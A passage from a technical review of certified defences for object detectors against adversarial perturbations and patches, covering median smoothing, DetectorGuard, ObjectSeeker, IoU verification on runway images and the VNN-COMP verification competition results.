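| YOLOv3 | no | label and location | 48.7% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| YOLOv3 | yes | none | 48.7% | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| YOLOv3 | yes | location | 48.7% | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| YOLOv3 | yes | label | 48.7% | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| YOLOv3 | yes | label and location | 48.7% | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | yes | label and location | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
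| Faster R-CNN | yes | label and location | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Even the best version loses a third of YOLOv3's clean AP and still guarantees very little. Removing the denoiser cuts certified AP by nine tenths. Using bins instead of a single sorted list more than triples certified AP.

The certified AP of 4.2% is lower than the share of objects the method certifies, because AP also depends on precision. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the smoothed YOLOv3 found 20.9% of the labelled objects and certified 11.4%. At a threshold of 0.2, it found 34.2% and certified 15.0%. Certified precision is the number of certified boxes divided by the largest number of boxes an attack might produce. At the 0.8 threshold, it was only 29.7%, compared with a precision of 91.9% on clean images.

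This also explains most of the gap in certified AP between the detectors. At a threshold of 0.8, all three had a certified recall of about 11%, so most objects had no certificate. The two R-CNN models, however, had a certified precision below 18%. For a car that must not miss a pedestrian, the three are closer than their certified APs suggest.

Lowering the confidence threshold can reduce certified recall. Without bins, reducing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 raised the smoothed YOLOv3's clean recall from 23.1% to 27.0% but cut its certified recall from 6.9% to 3.8%. The extra low-confidence boxes appear in only some noisy copies, and each one shifts the boxes after it to new slots. Sorting by confidence avoids this by putting weak boxes at the end of the list, and certified recall then rose slightly as the threshold fell. Sorting by location still gave better AP overall.

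The paper also varies the attacker's budget, testing its best configuration on the first 500 images at a threshold of 0.8. On these images, the smoothed detector had a clean recall of 16.1% and clean precision of 89.3%. The percentiles in the table follow from the lemma.

| Budget ε | Percentiles that bound the median | Certified recall | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 13.5% | 63.1% |
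| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 6.8% | 15.8% |

At the smallest budget, the method certifies more than four fifths of the objects that the smoothed detector finds. Certified recall is only 13.5% because the detector misses most objects at this threshold, even without an attack. Detecting those objects would take a better denoiser or a detector that copes better with noise, and a tighter proof could not help.

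### How loose the bound may be

Chiang and colleagues also attacked their most robust smoothed detector within the certified budget. They used Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which raises the scores of wrong labels and lowers those of the right ones for many boxes at once. The attack reduced recall by only 1.1%, much less than the certificate allows, so they conclude that the bound is probably quite loose.

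The attack may also have been too weak. It took 20 steps and estimated the direction of each step from only five noisy copies, so a more thorough search might do more damage. The true worst case is between the attack's result and the certificate.

The proof probably overstates somewhat how far an attacker can move a box, though. The lemma assumes the most fragile function that fits the observed percentiles, and a real detector is unlikely to be that fragile. The 16-corner check also assumes that an attacker can push all four coordinates to their worst values at once, even if pushing one edge inwards would in practice push another outwards.

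### What a budget of 0.36 allows

The paper does not state the size of the input images. For a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, a common setting for YOLOv3, the budget spread evenly is about an eighth of one brightness step per value. If the attacker can only change values by whole steps, the budget allows a one-step change to about 8,400 values, or 1.6% of the values in the image.

Ordinary camera effects change an image by more than the certified radius. Rounding a continuous image of that size to 8-bit values changes it by about 0.8 in l2 norm, and sensor noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step changes it by 2.8. Two successive frames from a parked car facing a motionless scene would therefore usually differ by more than the radius, and each would need its own certificate. The noise is mostly harmless because its direction is random, whereas an attacker chooses the most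 damaging direction.

No realistic physical attack stays within the budget. A sticker covering 40 by 40 pixels of a pedestrian could change those pixels by only 1.3 brightness steps on average, so it would have to match the clothing behind it almost perfectly. An attacker with access to the digital image could stay within the budget, but has little reason to stop at 0.36 unless a human or another program is checking for changes. Chiang and colleagues describe the certified AP as far below what real applications require, and suggest extending the method to patches as future work.

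As with classifiers, more noise would enlarge the radius only if the detector could still find objects in the noisier images. Doubling the radius this way would require noise of 128 brightness steps.

### Later smoothing work

No later smoothing paper appears to have raised certified AP for detectors on ordinary camera images. In July 2026, the appendix to LipSSD, by Lébé and colleagues, still presented median smoothing as the smoothing method for object detection. They consider it attractive because it certifies boxes and labels directly, but hard to deploy where delay matters because it needs 2,000 forward passes per image.

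*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested median smoothing on a much newer detector, YOLO11x, with 50 COCO images. The noise had a standard deviation of only one third or two thirds of a brightness step. Depending on the settings, the guaranteed IoU differed by 0.44 to 0.59 on average from the lowest IoU that an actual attack produced. This is further evidence that the bounds are loose, although the noise was about 100 to 200 times fainter than in the original experiments.

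Their own method reduced the gap to between 0.40 and 0.54, and it checks the original detector instead of a smoothed version. But its guarantee is different. With 98% confidence, at most 2% of the perturbations drawn from a chosen random distribution make the object disappear. This covers random disturbances, not worst-case attacks. The method also takes 37,000 samples per object.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how many samples classifier smoothing would need with very faint noise. Certifying a radius of 2/255 with noise of standard deviation σ equal to a third of a brightness step would take about 3.9 billion samples. The radius is then six times σ, and Φ(−6) is about one in a billion, so the proof depends on events that almost never occur in a sample of ordinary size.

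Smoothing has made more progress on other tasks, such as semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Each pixel keeps its place, so there are no boxes to match. The standard method, which Fischer and colleagues published in 2021 and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes, takes a separate vote for each pixel and abstains wherever the winning share is below a threshold. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that certifying every pixel at once would take too many samples, so the method certifies only the stable ones.

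*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) denoised images with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. This raised certified accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points over earlier methods. Even an older denoiser helped YOLOv3 a lot, so trying a diffusion model with detectors would be an obvious experiment. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved the technique but tested it only on classifiers.

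The same is true of work on speed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying classifiers almost ten times faster by approximating the network as linear near the input. If detectors gained the same speedup, certifying each image would still take the equivalent of about 200 forward passes.

Other researchers have looked for better ways to smooth numerical outputs. *Center Smoothing* (2021) finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, returns its centre and bounds how far that centre can move. This bounds the output as a whole rather than each coordinate separately. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, also use the gradient, which measures how quickly the smoothed output changes with the input, and the variance of the outputs. They obtained significantly tighter certificates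 than the previous best method when predicting the rotation of handwritten digits, a far simpler task than detection. They describe smoothing for regression as under-explored.

Median smoothing has spread to other applications. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses it to protect image-quality scores, *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses it to bound predictions of where people will walk, and *COMMIT* (2024) uses it to bound the confidence of detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data.

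*TrajRS* (2026) takes a simpler approach to pedestrian trajectories. It checks whether a prediction lies within a safe distance of the true path, which turns the problem back into a yes-or-no vote. The equivalent check for a detector would be whether any box with the right label overlaps the pedestrian with an IoU above 0.5, which would need no sorting or bins. But this check would need the pedestrian's true position, so it could certify a detector's results on labelled test images and not on the road.

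## Masking: proving that a patch cannot hide an object

A printed sticker changes an image far more than median smoothing can certify, but it changes only one region. As with classifiers, a mask that hides this region removes the attacker's influence, so the detector returns the same boxes as it would for the clean image under the same mask. But the defender doesn't know where the sticker is, and a mask that hides it may also hide most of a pedestrian.

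Two certified defences protect detectors against patches that hide objects. DetectorGuard limits how many of a network's features a patch can reach and raises an alarm if something is wrong. ObjectSeeker uses masks and always returns boxes.

### DetectorGuard: comparing boxes with an objectness map

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first certified defence against these attacks. It runs an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, alongside a second network that only estimates where objects are. If the second network finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alarm.

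The second network is a BagNet, in which each feature depends only on a small square of pixels, here 33 by 33. It turns a 416 by 416 image into a grid of 48 by 48 features, spaced 8 pixels apart. A 32 by 32 patch can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304 in the grid. In a standard ResNet-50, a feature can depend on a square 483 pixels wide, so the same patch could affect every feature.

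DetectorGuard then takes four steps:

1. It slides a window of 8 by 8 features over the grid and adds up the evidence for each class at every position, counting negative evidence as zero.
2. It gives each cell of the grid the total evidence from the windows that contain it. If the strongest object class exceeds a threshold, it marks the cell, without recording the class. The marked cells form the objectness map.
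3. It erases all marks that lie inside a box from the ordinary detector.
4. It raises an alarm if a dense cluster of marks remains. Otherwise, it outputs the ordinary detector's boxes.

Because negative evidence counts as zero, an attacker can at most remove an affected feature's evidence for an object. The proof therefore calculates the worst case by setting all affected features to zero and repeating the first two steps. An object is certified if the detector finds it in the clean image and, for every allowed patch position, a dense cluster of marks remains inside its true box.

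For a certified object, DetectorGuard always outputs a box that overlaps the object or raises an alarm. If no box overlaps the object, the cluster is not erased and triggers the alarm. But the box can have any label and any size, so a box labelled "bird" would satisfy the guarantee for a pedestrian, as would a box around the whole image.

The second network is much less accurate than an ordinary detector, but its misses do no harm on clean images because the system keeps the detector's box when the map has no marks there. Xiang and Mittal could therefore set a high threshold for marking cells, which keeps false alarms rare but also reduces the number of certificates. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs in 20 classes, YOLOv4's AP fell from 92.9% to 92.4%. Certified recall was 24.6% for patches far from the object, 18.6% for patches close to it and 7.5% for patches on it.

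A better detector would hardly help. When Xiang and Mittal replaced YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, these figures rose only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%. Shrinking the patch from 32 to 8 pixels wide added less than 3 percentage points for close patches and patches on the object. The bottleneck is the second network, and Xiang and Mittal expect better certified classifiers to improve the results. The only alternative they tested had the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at the time, but it reduced certified recall for patches on the object from 8.3% to 4.7% because its worst-case bound was looser.

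### ObjectSeeker: hiding one side of the image at a time

ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues published a year later, needs no second network. It works with any detector and takes five steps:

1. It draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones. Each line divides the image in two, and blanking out either side gives a mask, which makes 120 masks.
2. It runs the detector on the original image, which gives the base boxes, and on the 120 masked copies, which give the masked boxes.
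3. It deletes each masked box if a base box with the same label covers more than a fraction τ of its area. The default τ is 0.6.
4. It groups the remaining masked boxes that largely overlap and merges each group into one box.
5. It outputs the base boxes and the merged boxes.

On a clean image, the detector finds most objects without any masks, so the third step deletes most masked boxes and the output hardly changes. If a patch hides an object from the detector, that object has no base box, so the third step keeps its masked boxes.

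The masks do not depend on the size or shape of the patch. If a line does not cross the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of it, and blanking out that side removes the patch. PatchCleanser, by contrast, needs to know the patch size in advance.

How much of the object remains visible depends on where the patch is. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 100 pixels wide and extends from row 200 to row 400 of a 640 by 640 image. The patch is 64 by 64 pixels, or 1% of the image. If the patch is on a wall to the right of the pedestrian, a mask over the right side of the image removes it and leaves the pedestrian fully visible. If the patch is in the middle of the pedestrian's body, it covers rows 268 to 332. The lines are 21 pixels apart, so the best mask blanks out everything above row 336. This leaves the lowest 64 rows, or 32% of the box, and the detector has to recognise the pedestrian from the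 legs. Another mask leaves the top 52 rows, which show the head and shoulders.

### Why a good box survives the pruning

Suppose the detector finds part of the object in a masked copy that hides the patch. The attacker cannot change the resulting masked box, but may control all the base boxes, since the patch is visible in the original image. The attacker can therefore try to create a base box that covers as little of the object as possible but just over 60% of the masked box, so that the third step deletes the masked box.

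The proof limits how well this can work. Call the masked box bm, the object's true box bgt and the attacker's base box bb, and write |b| for the area of a box. To delete bm, the base box must satisfy

|bm ∩ bb| > τ × |bm|.

Of this shared area, at most |bm outside bgt| can lie outside the object. The rest lies inside it, so

|bgt ∩ bb| > τ × |bm| − |bm outside bgt|.

Dividing by the object's area shows that the base box covers more than this share of the object:

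(|bm| × τ − |bm outside bgt|) / |bgt|.

If this value exceeds a chosen threshold T, the output always contains a correctly labelled box that covers more than T of the object. If no base box deletes bm, bm covers at least that share, and merging it with other boxes can only increase its coverage.

If an object measures 100 by 100 pixels and a masked box covers exactly its left half, the masked box has an area of 5,000 pixels, all inside the object. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 0.6 × 5,000 / 10,000, or 30%. If the masked box also extends 20 pixels beyond the object's left edge, its area is 7,000 pixels, of which 2,000 are outside the object, and the guarantee falls to (0.6 × 7,000 − 2,000) / 10,000, or 22%. Even a masked box that matches the object perfectly guarantees only 60%. A larger τ would guarantee more coverage but leave more duplicate boxes in the output.

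The procedure certifies an object if, for every allowed patch position, at least one mask removes the patch and yields a good enough box. This check requires the object's true box and the patch's size and shape, so researchers can only run it on labelled test images. The running system doesn't need this information, but it cannot determine which objects on the road would qualify for a certificate.

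### Results by patch position

Xiang and colleagues tested a square patch covering 1% of the pixels at positions over, close to and far from the object. A patch is over the object if any part of it lies inside the object's box, far from the object if the gap between them exceeds 10% of the image's height and width, and close otherwise. They set T to zero and chose confidence thresholds at which the detector finds 80% of the objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% of those in clean COCO images.

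The tests on KITTI, a driving dataset, covered cars, pedestrians and cyclists. YOLOR is a fast one-stage detector, and Swin is a transformer-based version of Mask R-CNN. The last three columns give certified recall.

| Images | Detector | Defence | AP undefended | AP with defence | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
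| VOC | YOLOR | DetectorGuard | 94.3% | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | Swin | ObjectSeeker | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO | YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | YOLOR | DetectorGuard | 70.3% | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | Swin | ObjectSeeker | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| KITTI | YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 93.2% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
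| KITTI | YOLOR | DetectorGuard | 93.2% | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | Swin | ObjectSeeker | 89.5% | 89.4% | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects than DetectorGuard in every comparison and lowers clean AP by at most 1.4 points. Its guarantee also covers the object's label. If ObjectSeeker ignores labels, as DetectorGuard does, its certified recall with YOLOR on VOC rises by about three points in each position.

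The last column matters most because an attacker who can put the patch anywhere will choose the worst position. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against all positions combined was identical to certified recall for patches over the object. Against such an attacker, ObjectSeeker with YOLOR protects 18 of every 100 objects on VOC and 10 on KITTI. The higher figures apply only if the attacker cannot put the patch on the object, for example if they can put up a poster next to a stop sign but cannot touch the sign. The last column always applies to someone who wears a patch to avoid detection, because the patch is then over the object.

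Small objects account for part of the weakness. In the test sets, 9.7% of VOC objects and 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch, which can often cover them completely. The threat model excludes complete coverage in principle, but the tests still count these objects as failures. If none of them received a certificate, the 15.5% on COCO would be 29% of the objects larger than the patch. Small objects are also common in KITTI, where Xiang and Mittal found that 44.6% of objects cover less than 0.6% of the image. They argue that missing a large, nearby object is much more serious than missing a small, distant one. Both defences certify large objects more often. The KITTI results combine all three classes, so they do not show how well either defence protects pedestrians.

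Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image reduced ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC for patches over the object, but barely changed it for close and far patches. Patch shape made little difference. For rectangles with the same area, from 16 times as wide as high to 16 times as high as wide, certified recall for patches over the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%.

### What counts as detecting an object

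With T at zero, any output box with the right label counts if it overlaps the object at all. The condition in the proof then only requires more than 40% of the masked box's area to lie on the object, however small that box is. This is why certified recall on KITTI could reach 82.3% although the detector found only 80% of the objects in clean images. The clean test is much stricter because it requires an IoU above 0.5.

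Xiang and colleagues reply that T = 0 still requires the system to find some part of the object and allows a fair comparison with DetectorGuard, which cannot guarantee more. They consider T = 0 sufficient for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, but suggest a higher threshold for a robot that has to steer around large obstacles. Xiang and Mittal argue that detecting part of a pedestrian is enough for a car to make the right decision. That is plausible for deciding whether to brake but less plausible for deciding when, because software that estimates distance from where a box meets the road would get the distance wrong if the box covered only the pedestrian's head.

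Xiang and colleagues also averaged certified recall over different values of T, using YOLOR on VOC. The averages were 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close ones and 4.35% for patches over the object. With τ = 0.6, no object can be certified at T = 0.6 or higher. If every certificate for a far patch held up to that limit, the average would be about 0.6 × 58.9%, or 35.3%, which is close to the 34.5% reported. Almost all of these certificates therefore guarantee nearly as much coverage as the method allows. For patches over the object, the same calculation gives 10.8%, more than twice the actual average, so many of the certificates behind the 18.0% guarantee coverage of only a small part of the object.

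A box around the whole image also satisfies the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but respond that a defence cannot output such boxes all the time, because it is not told which images contain a patch, and huge boxes on clean images would ruin its AP. High certified recall together with high clean AP is therefore a real achievement, but it does not ensure that the boxes are useful during an attack.

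They even show that any defence that raises alarms can be turned into one that never does, by replacing each alarm with an image-sized box for every class. All its certificates remain valid, because one of those boxes has the right label and covers the object completely. The guarantee behind an ObjectSeeker box is therefore no stronger than the guarantee behind an alarm. In practice, ObjectSeeker has the advantage that its boxes are usually a reasonable size.

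A variant of ObjectSeeker does certify the box's position, using IoU instead of coverage. It uses masked boxes that are well away from the mask, and deletes one only if its IoU with another box exceeds 0.8. Let A be the part of the object that the masked box misses, B the part it covers, and C the part of the masked box outside the object. The remaining box then has an IoU with the object of more than

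(0.8 × B − 0.2 × C) / (A + B + C).

Suppose a masked box is the same size as the 100 by 200 pixel pedestrian but 10 pixels too far to the right. Then B is 18,000, A and C are 2,000 each, and the guaranteed IoU is 14,000 / 22,000, or 0.64. At 20 pixels, the guaranteed IoU is exactly 0.50, and the object narrowly fails the usual test.

With YOLOR, this variant certified an IoU above 0.5 for 48.3% of VOC objects (clean AP 92.8%) and 37.8% of COCO objects (clean AP 69.2%). These figures apply only to far patches. Xiang and colleagues say the same guarantee is significantly harder to achieve for close patches and patches over the object, and leave it to future work.

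All these figures also depend on the detector's confidence threshold. Certified recall on VOC rises with clean recall, and Xiang and colleagues chose a clean recall of 80% because precision drops quickly above that. A carmaker that raised the threshold to avoid needless braking would get fewer certificates than the table suggests. Masked boxes have a separate, higher threshold, which is never below 0.8 for YOLOR on VOC. Lowering this second threshold would certify more objects but also admit more false boxes.

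### Invented objects

Neither defence gives any guarantee against false objects. ObjectSeeker may even make them easier to create, because it keeps every base box and every masked box that no base box covers. A patch that produces a confident false pedestrian in one masked copy can therefore add it to the output. The proof has no equivalent of the certified precision that Chiang and colleagues reported for median smoothing.

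Xiang and Mittal focus on attacks that hide objects because a system cannot correct the label of an object it never found. They add that a car that mistakes an oncoming vehicle for a pedestrian can still stop. To remove boxes around objects that don't exist, they suggest running a robust classifier on the contents of each box and deleting the box if the classifier finds only background. If the patch fills most of the box, the false box may remain. They consider this acceptable because a patch has no correct label, but a car that brakes for a patch would still be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

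They present this extra check as an empirical defence, without a proof, and the ObjectSeeker paper also mentions it as an option. The check could weaken the certificates against hiding, because both proofs assume that the final output keeps certain boxes. A classifier that deletes a real pedestrian's box would break the guarantee unless the classifier had its own certificate.

### More than one patch

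ObjectSeeker's standard masks can fail completely against two patches. If one patch is in the top left corner of the image and the other is in the bottom right, any mask that removes both blanks out almost everything. Xiang and colleagues therefore tried combining masks in pairs, such as one over the left side and one over the right, which leaves a strip in the middle.

A test with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the pixels, used 200 VOC images and every pair from a smaller set of 40 masks. Clean AP stayed at 94.4%. Certified recall was 51.7% with both patches far from the object, 24.6% with close patches and 5.1% with patches over the object. These recall figures are optimistic because there were too many combinations of patch positions to check them all. The test covered only one in 2,500, so an object that passed could still be vulnerable to an unchecked combination.

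Xiang and Mittal ran a similar test of DetectorGuard on 50 images, with one in 16 combinations. One patch of 32 by 32 pixels left 8.7% of objects certified when it was over the object. Two patches of 16 by 16 pixels left 5.0%, although their total area was half as large. Patches far from the object made no difference. Xiang and Mittal argue that several patches must be near the object, and therefore near each other, to do much damage, so one larger patch could cover them all. A certificate for that larger patch would then be enough, but it would be harder to obtain.

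In their survey, Xiang and colleagues point out another problem for cars: a patch grows in the image as the car approaches. A sticker that covers 0.25% of the image at 40 metres covers 1% at 20 metres and 4% at 10 metres. ObjectSeeker's masks need no adjustment, but a certificate for a 1% patch does not apply to a 4% patch. The object grows at the same rate as the patch, so the share of it that remains visible changes little, and a new certificate at close range may well be possible.

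The certificates hold for any pixel values in the patch. This is stricter than a real attack requires, because the printer's colours and the lighting limit how a printed patch can look.

### Later work and the 2025 benchmark

The 2023 survey listed only DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker as certified patch defences for detectors. No certified successor appears to have followed by late 2026. HiCert, CertMask, MRCert and CrossCert (2024) all protect classifiers, so their guarantees concern a single label. Anyone adapting them to a detector would first have to decide which changes to its list of boxes count as a failure.

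Most of the recent patch defences for detectors are empirical. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues tested nine of them on 94,000 images with 94 patches from 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. On average, hiding attacks reduced the undefended detectors' AP on people to 30.7%. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76%.

The results behind these averages vary widely between patches. SAC, which is designed to locate and remove the patch, achieved an AP of 51.8% against one attack but only 4.2% against another, AdvCloak. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's images raised its AP against AdvCloak to 71.3%, even though those images included no AdvCloak patches. ObjectSeeker works without recognising the patch, so its certificates do not depend on what the patch looks like.

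Zheng and colleagues compared certified and empirical defences using a single attack method, T-SEA. With Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker scored an AP of 71.5% and DetectorGuard 70.6%, compared with 86.1% for NutNet and 43.7% without a defence. A second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's score by 0.4 points and NutNet's by 2.6.

Zheng and colleagues did not adapt T-SEA to any of the defences, and they discuss adaptive attacks only for the empirical ones. For the certified defences they rely on the proofs, which cover only certified objects. The benchmark's patches are on the people they are meant to hide, where ObjectSeeker certifies the fewest objects. Nobody appears to have measured how well ObjectSeeker protects uncertified objects against an attack designed to defeat it.

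Such an attack would be harder than the low certified recall suggests. An object fails certification if, for some patch position, the detector finds no box that is good enough in any masked copy that hides the patch. Even then, the attacker needs a single patch that hides the object in the original image and in every masked copy that shows part of the patch.

The empirical defences that best withstood adaptive attacks may have done so partly because it is hard to optimise a patch against them. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large and complex segmentation model, which makes it hard to calculate how to improve a patch, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its diffusion model. A better method of searching for patches might overcome both obstacles. PAD also did worse than many other defences in tests with printed patches, because it mistook people for patches and removed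 them from the image.

Developers could combine ObjectSeeker with an empirical defence such as NutNet, which would process the original image while the masked copies go straight to the detector. ObjectSeeker's proof holds whatever the base boxes are, so every certificate would remain valid. Objects without a certificate would have some protection against known attacks. Clean AP might change, because the base boxes determine which duplicates ObjectSeeker removes.

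## Formal verification and Lipschitz limits for detectors

Median smoothing and masking treat the detector as a black box and change only the images it receives. Bound propagation and Lipschitz constraints work on the network's layers, so they need no noisy or masked copies of the image. For detectors, bound propagation has so far produced proofs only for small or simplified networks. Lipschitz constraints have made detectors more robust but have not yet produced proofs.

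### Bounding the box, then the IoU

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) present a method, later named VerifIoU, for verifying a detector that finds the runway during an aircraft's approach. They prove that the IoU between the predicted box and the true box stays at 0.5 or higher for every allowed change to the image.

The method first uses an existing verification tool to compute an interval for each of the four box coordinates, covering every value that an allowed change could produce. It then finds the lowest IoU of any box whose coordinates lie in those intervals.

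The second step needs its own method because verification tools mostly handle linear properties, such as one score exceeding another, and IoU is not linear. Suppose a predicted box matches the 100 by 200 pixel pedestrian on three sides and only its right edge moves. The IoU is 0.50 when the box is 50 pixels wide, 1.00 at 100 pixels, 0.50 at 200 and 0.33 at 300. It rises and then falls, so it is not monotone. It is not convex because the value at 100 lies above a straight line from the value at 50 to the value at 200, and it is not concave because the value at 200 lies below a straight line from the value at 100 to the value at 300.

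The simplest solution is to apply interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula. Suppose the first step shows that every edge of the predicted box stays within 10 pixels of the pedestrian's true box, which has an area of 20,000 pixels:

- The predicted box is 80 to 120 pixels wide and 180 to 220 high, so its area is between 14,400 and 26,400.
- The overlap is 80 to 100 pixels wide and 180 to 200 high, so its area is between 14,400 and 20,000.
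- The two boxes together cover at most 20,000 + 26,400 − 14,400 = 32,000 pixels.
- The IoU is therefore at least 14,400 / 32,000 = 0.45.

This bound is below 0.5, so the proof fails. But no single box could produce it, because the smallest overlap requires all edges to move inwards and the largest area requires them all to move outwards. The same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 20,000 / 14,400 = 1.39, although an IoU cannot exceed 1.

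Cohen and colleagues' "Optimal IoU" bound avoids this problem. Moving one coordinate further from its true value never raises the IoU, whatever the other three are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every coordinate at one end of its interval, which leaves the same 16 combinations that median smoothing checks. In the example, the worst case has all four edges 10 pixels inwards, which gives an IoU of 80 × 180 / 20,000 = 0.72, so the proof now succeeds. No valid method could get a higher lower bound from the same four intervals.

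### Results on runway images

The runway experiments used 40 synthetic images from the LARD dataset, showing approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport and resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers. Judging by its layer sizes, it has about 17 million weights, nearly all in one layer.

Cohen and colleagues tested three kinds of change. White noise can change each pixel value independently, up to a limit. A brightness change adds the same amount to every value, and a contrast change multiplies every value by the same factor. The table shows the share of boxes they certified when the first step used CROWN, the linear-bound method that α,β-CROWN builds on.

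| Change | Size | Certified, operator by operator | Certified, Optimal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, white noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of one brightness step, and a brightness change of 0.008 is about two steps. The method tolerates larger brightness changes because they have only one free value, whereas the noise has 196,608. With so few images, one image can change a percentage by almost three points.

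The choice of method in the first step mattered even more than the IoU bound. Plain interval propagation certified no boxes. A hybrid of intervals and CROWN certified only 8.3% at the lowest noise level in the table, even with the Optimal IoU bound. The first step also takes nearly all the computing time.

The network was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. On one distant image, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34. An error of a few pixels lowers IoU more when the object looks small in the image, as a distant runway or pedestrian does.

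A complete landing system would also need a second network, which finds the runway's corners in a crop around the predicted box. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with published proofs for such a network by taking the smaller of the two certified noise limits. The noise level at which every image had a certificate fell from 0.0002 to 0.00000001. They call this combination naive, and even this result may be optimistic, because noise can shift the first network's box and the second network may then receive a different crop from the one its proof covers.

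The tested detector is also much simpler than those in cars. It outputs exactly one box, without a confidence score, so there are no competing candidates and no non-maximum suppression. The theory covers several candidates, but only if the same one ranks first throughout the perturbation. Cohen and colleagues leave suppression and YOLO detectors to future work.

*ROSAR* (2024), a paper on object detection in sonar images, considers formal verification infeasible in most cases for detectors as large as YOLOX and relies on attacks instead. Lébé and colleagues describe one step towards larger detectors. In 2025, Nirala and Sarkar trained a modified YOLOv2 to find runways in 128 by 128 pixel crops and certified it with interval bounds.

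### Detectors in the verification competition

The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, includes detectors among its benchmarks. Each tool receives a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property, and must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table shows its results on the benchmarks closest to detection in traffic.

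| Benchmark | Network | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Reduced YOLOv2, 52 by 52 pixel images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | Traffic-sign detector, two free inputs | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Classifiers with mostly binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

In the YOLO benchmark, the network divides the image into 13 by 13 cells and outputs five candidate boxes for each, or 845 in total. The property holds if at least one candidate still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. On a machine with one GPU, α,β-CROWN usually took about 2.2 seconds per proof, and four to seven seconds for harder ones, excluding startup time. No tool settled the remaining six properties within the limit of about five minutes. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, proved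 64 of the 72 and came second in the competition overall.

These results are far better than anything for a full-size detector, but the task is much easier. A 640 by 640 pixel image has about 150 times as many pixels as the benchmark's images. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, replaced YOLOv2's backbone with a much smaller one, and used adversarial training. The competition report does not give the size of the perturbations, so the 66 proofs cannot be compared with certified recall elsewhere. The proofs also cover only the candidate boxes before suppression, which could still delete a candidate proved to survive the perturbation if a box in a worse position scores higher.

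CCTSDB-YOLO is a benchmark for detecting Chinese traffic signs. Four tools solved it completely, and most of its properties were false. Ladner and colleagues do not describe these properties, but they have only two free inputs, so they cannot cover the patch attacker of the previous section. Even a 10 by 10 pixel colour patch lets the attacker choose 300 values.

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million input values, about as many as a 640 by 640 colour image. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties. Current tools can therefore disprove a property at that input size, but these benchmarks include no proof for a detector that large.

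### LipSSD: limiting how much each layer can magnify

In 2020, Becktor and colleagues built a Lipschitz-constrained detector for use at sea, but tested it only against noise and blur. LipSSD applies stricter constraints to the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), and Lébé and colleagues tested it against attacks.

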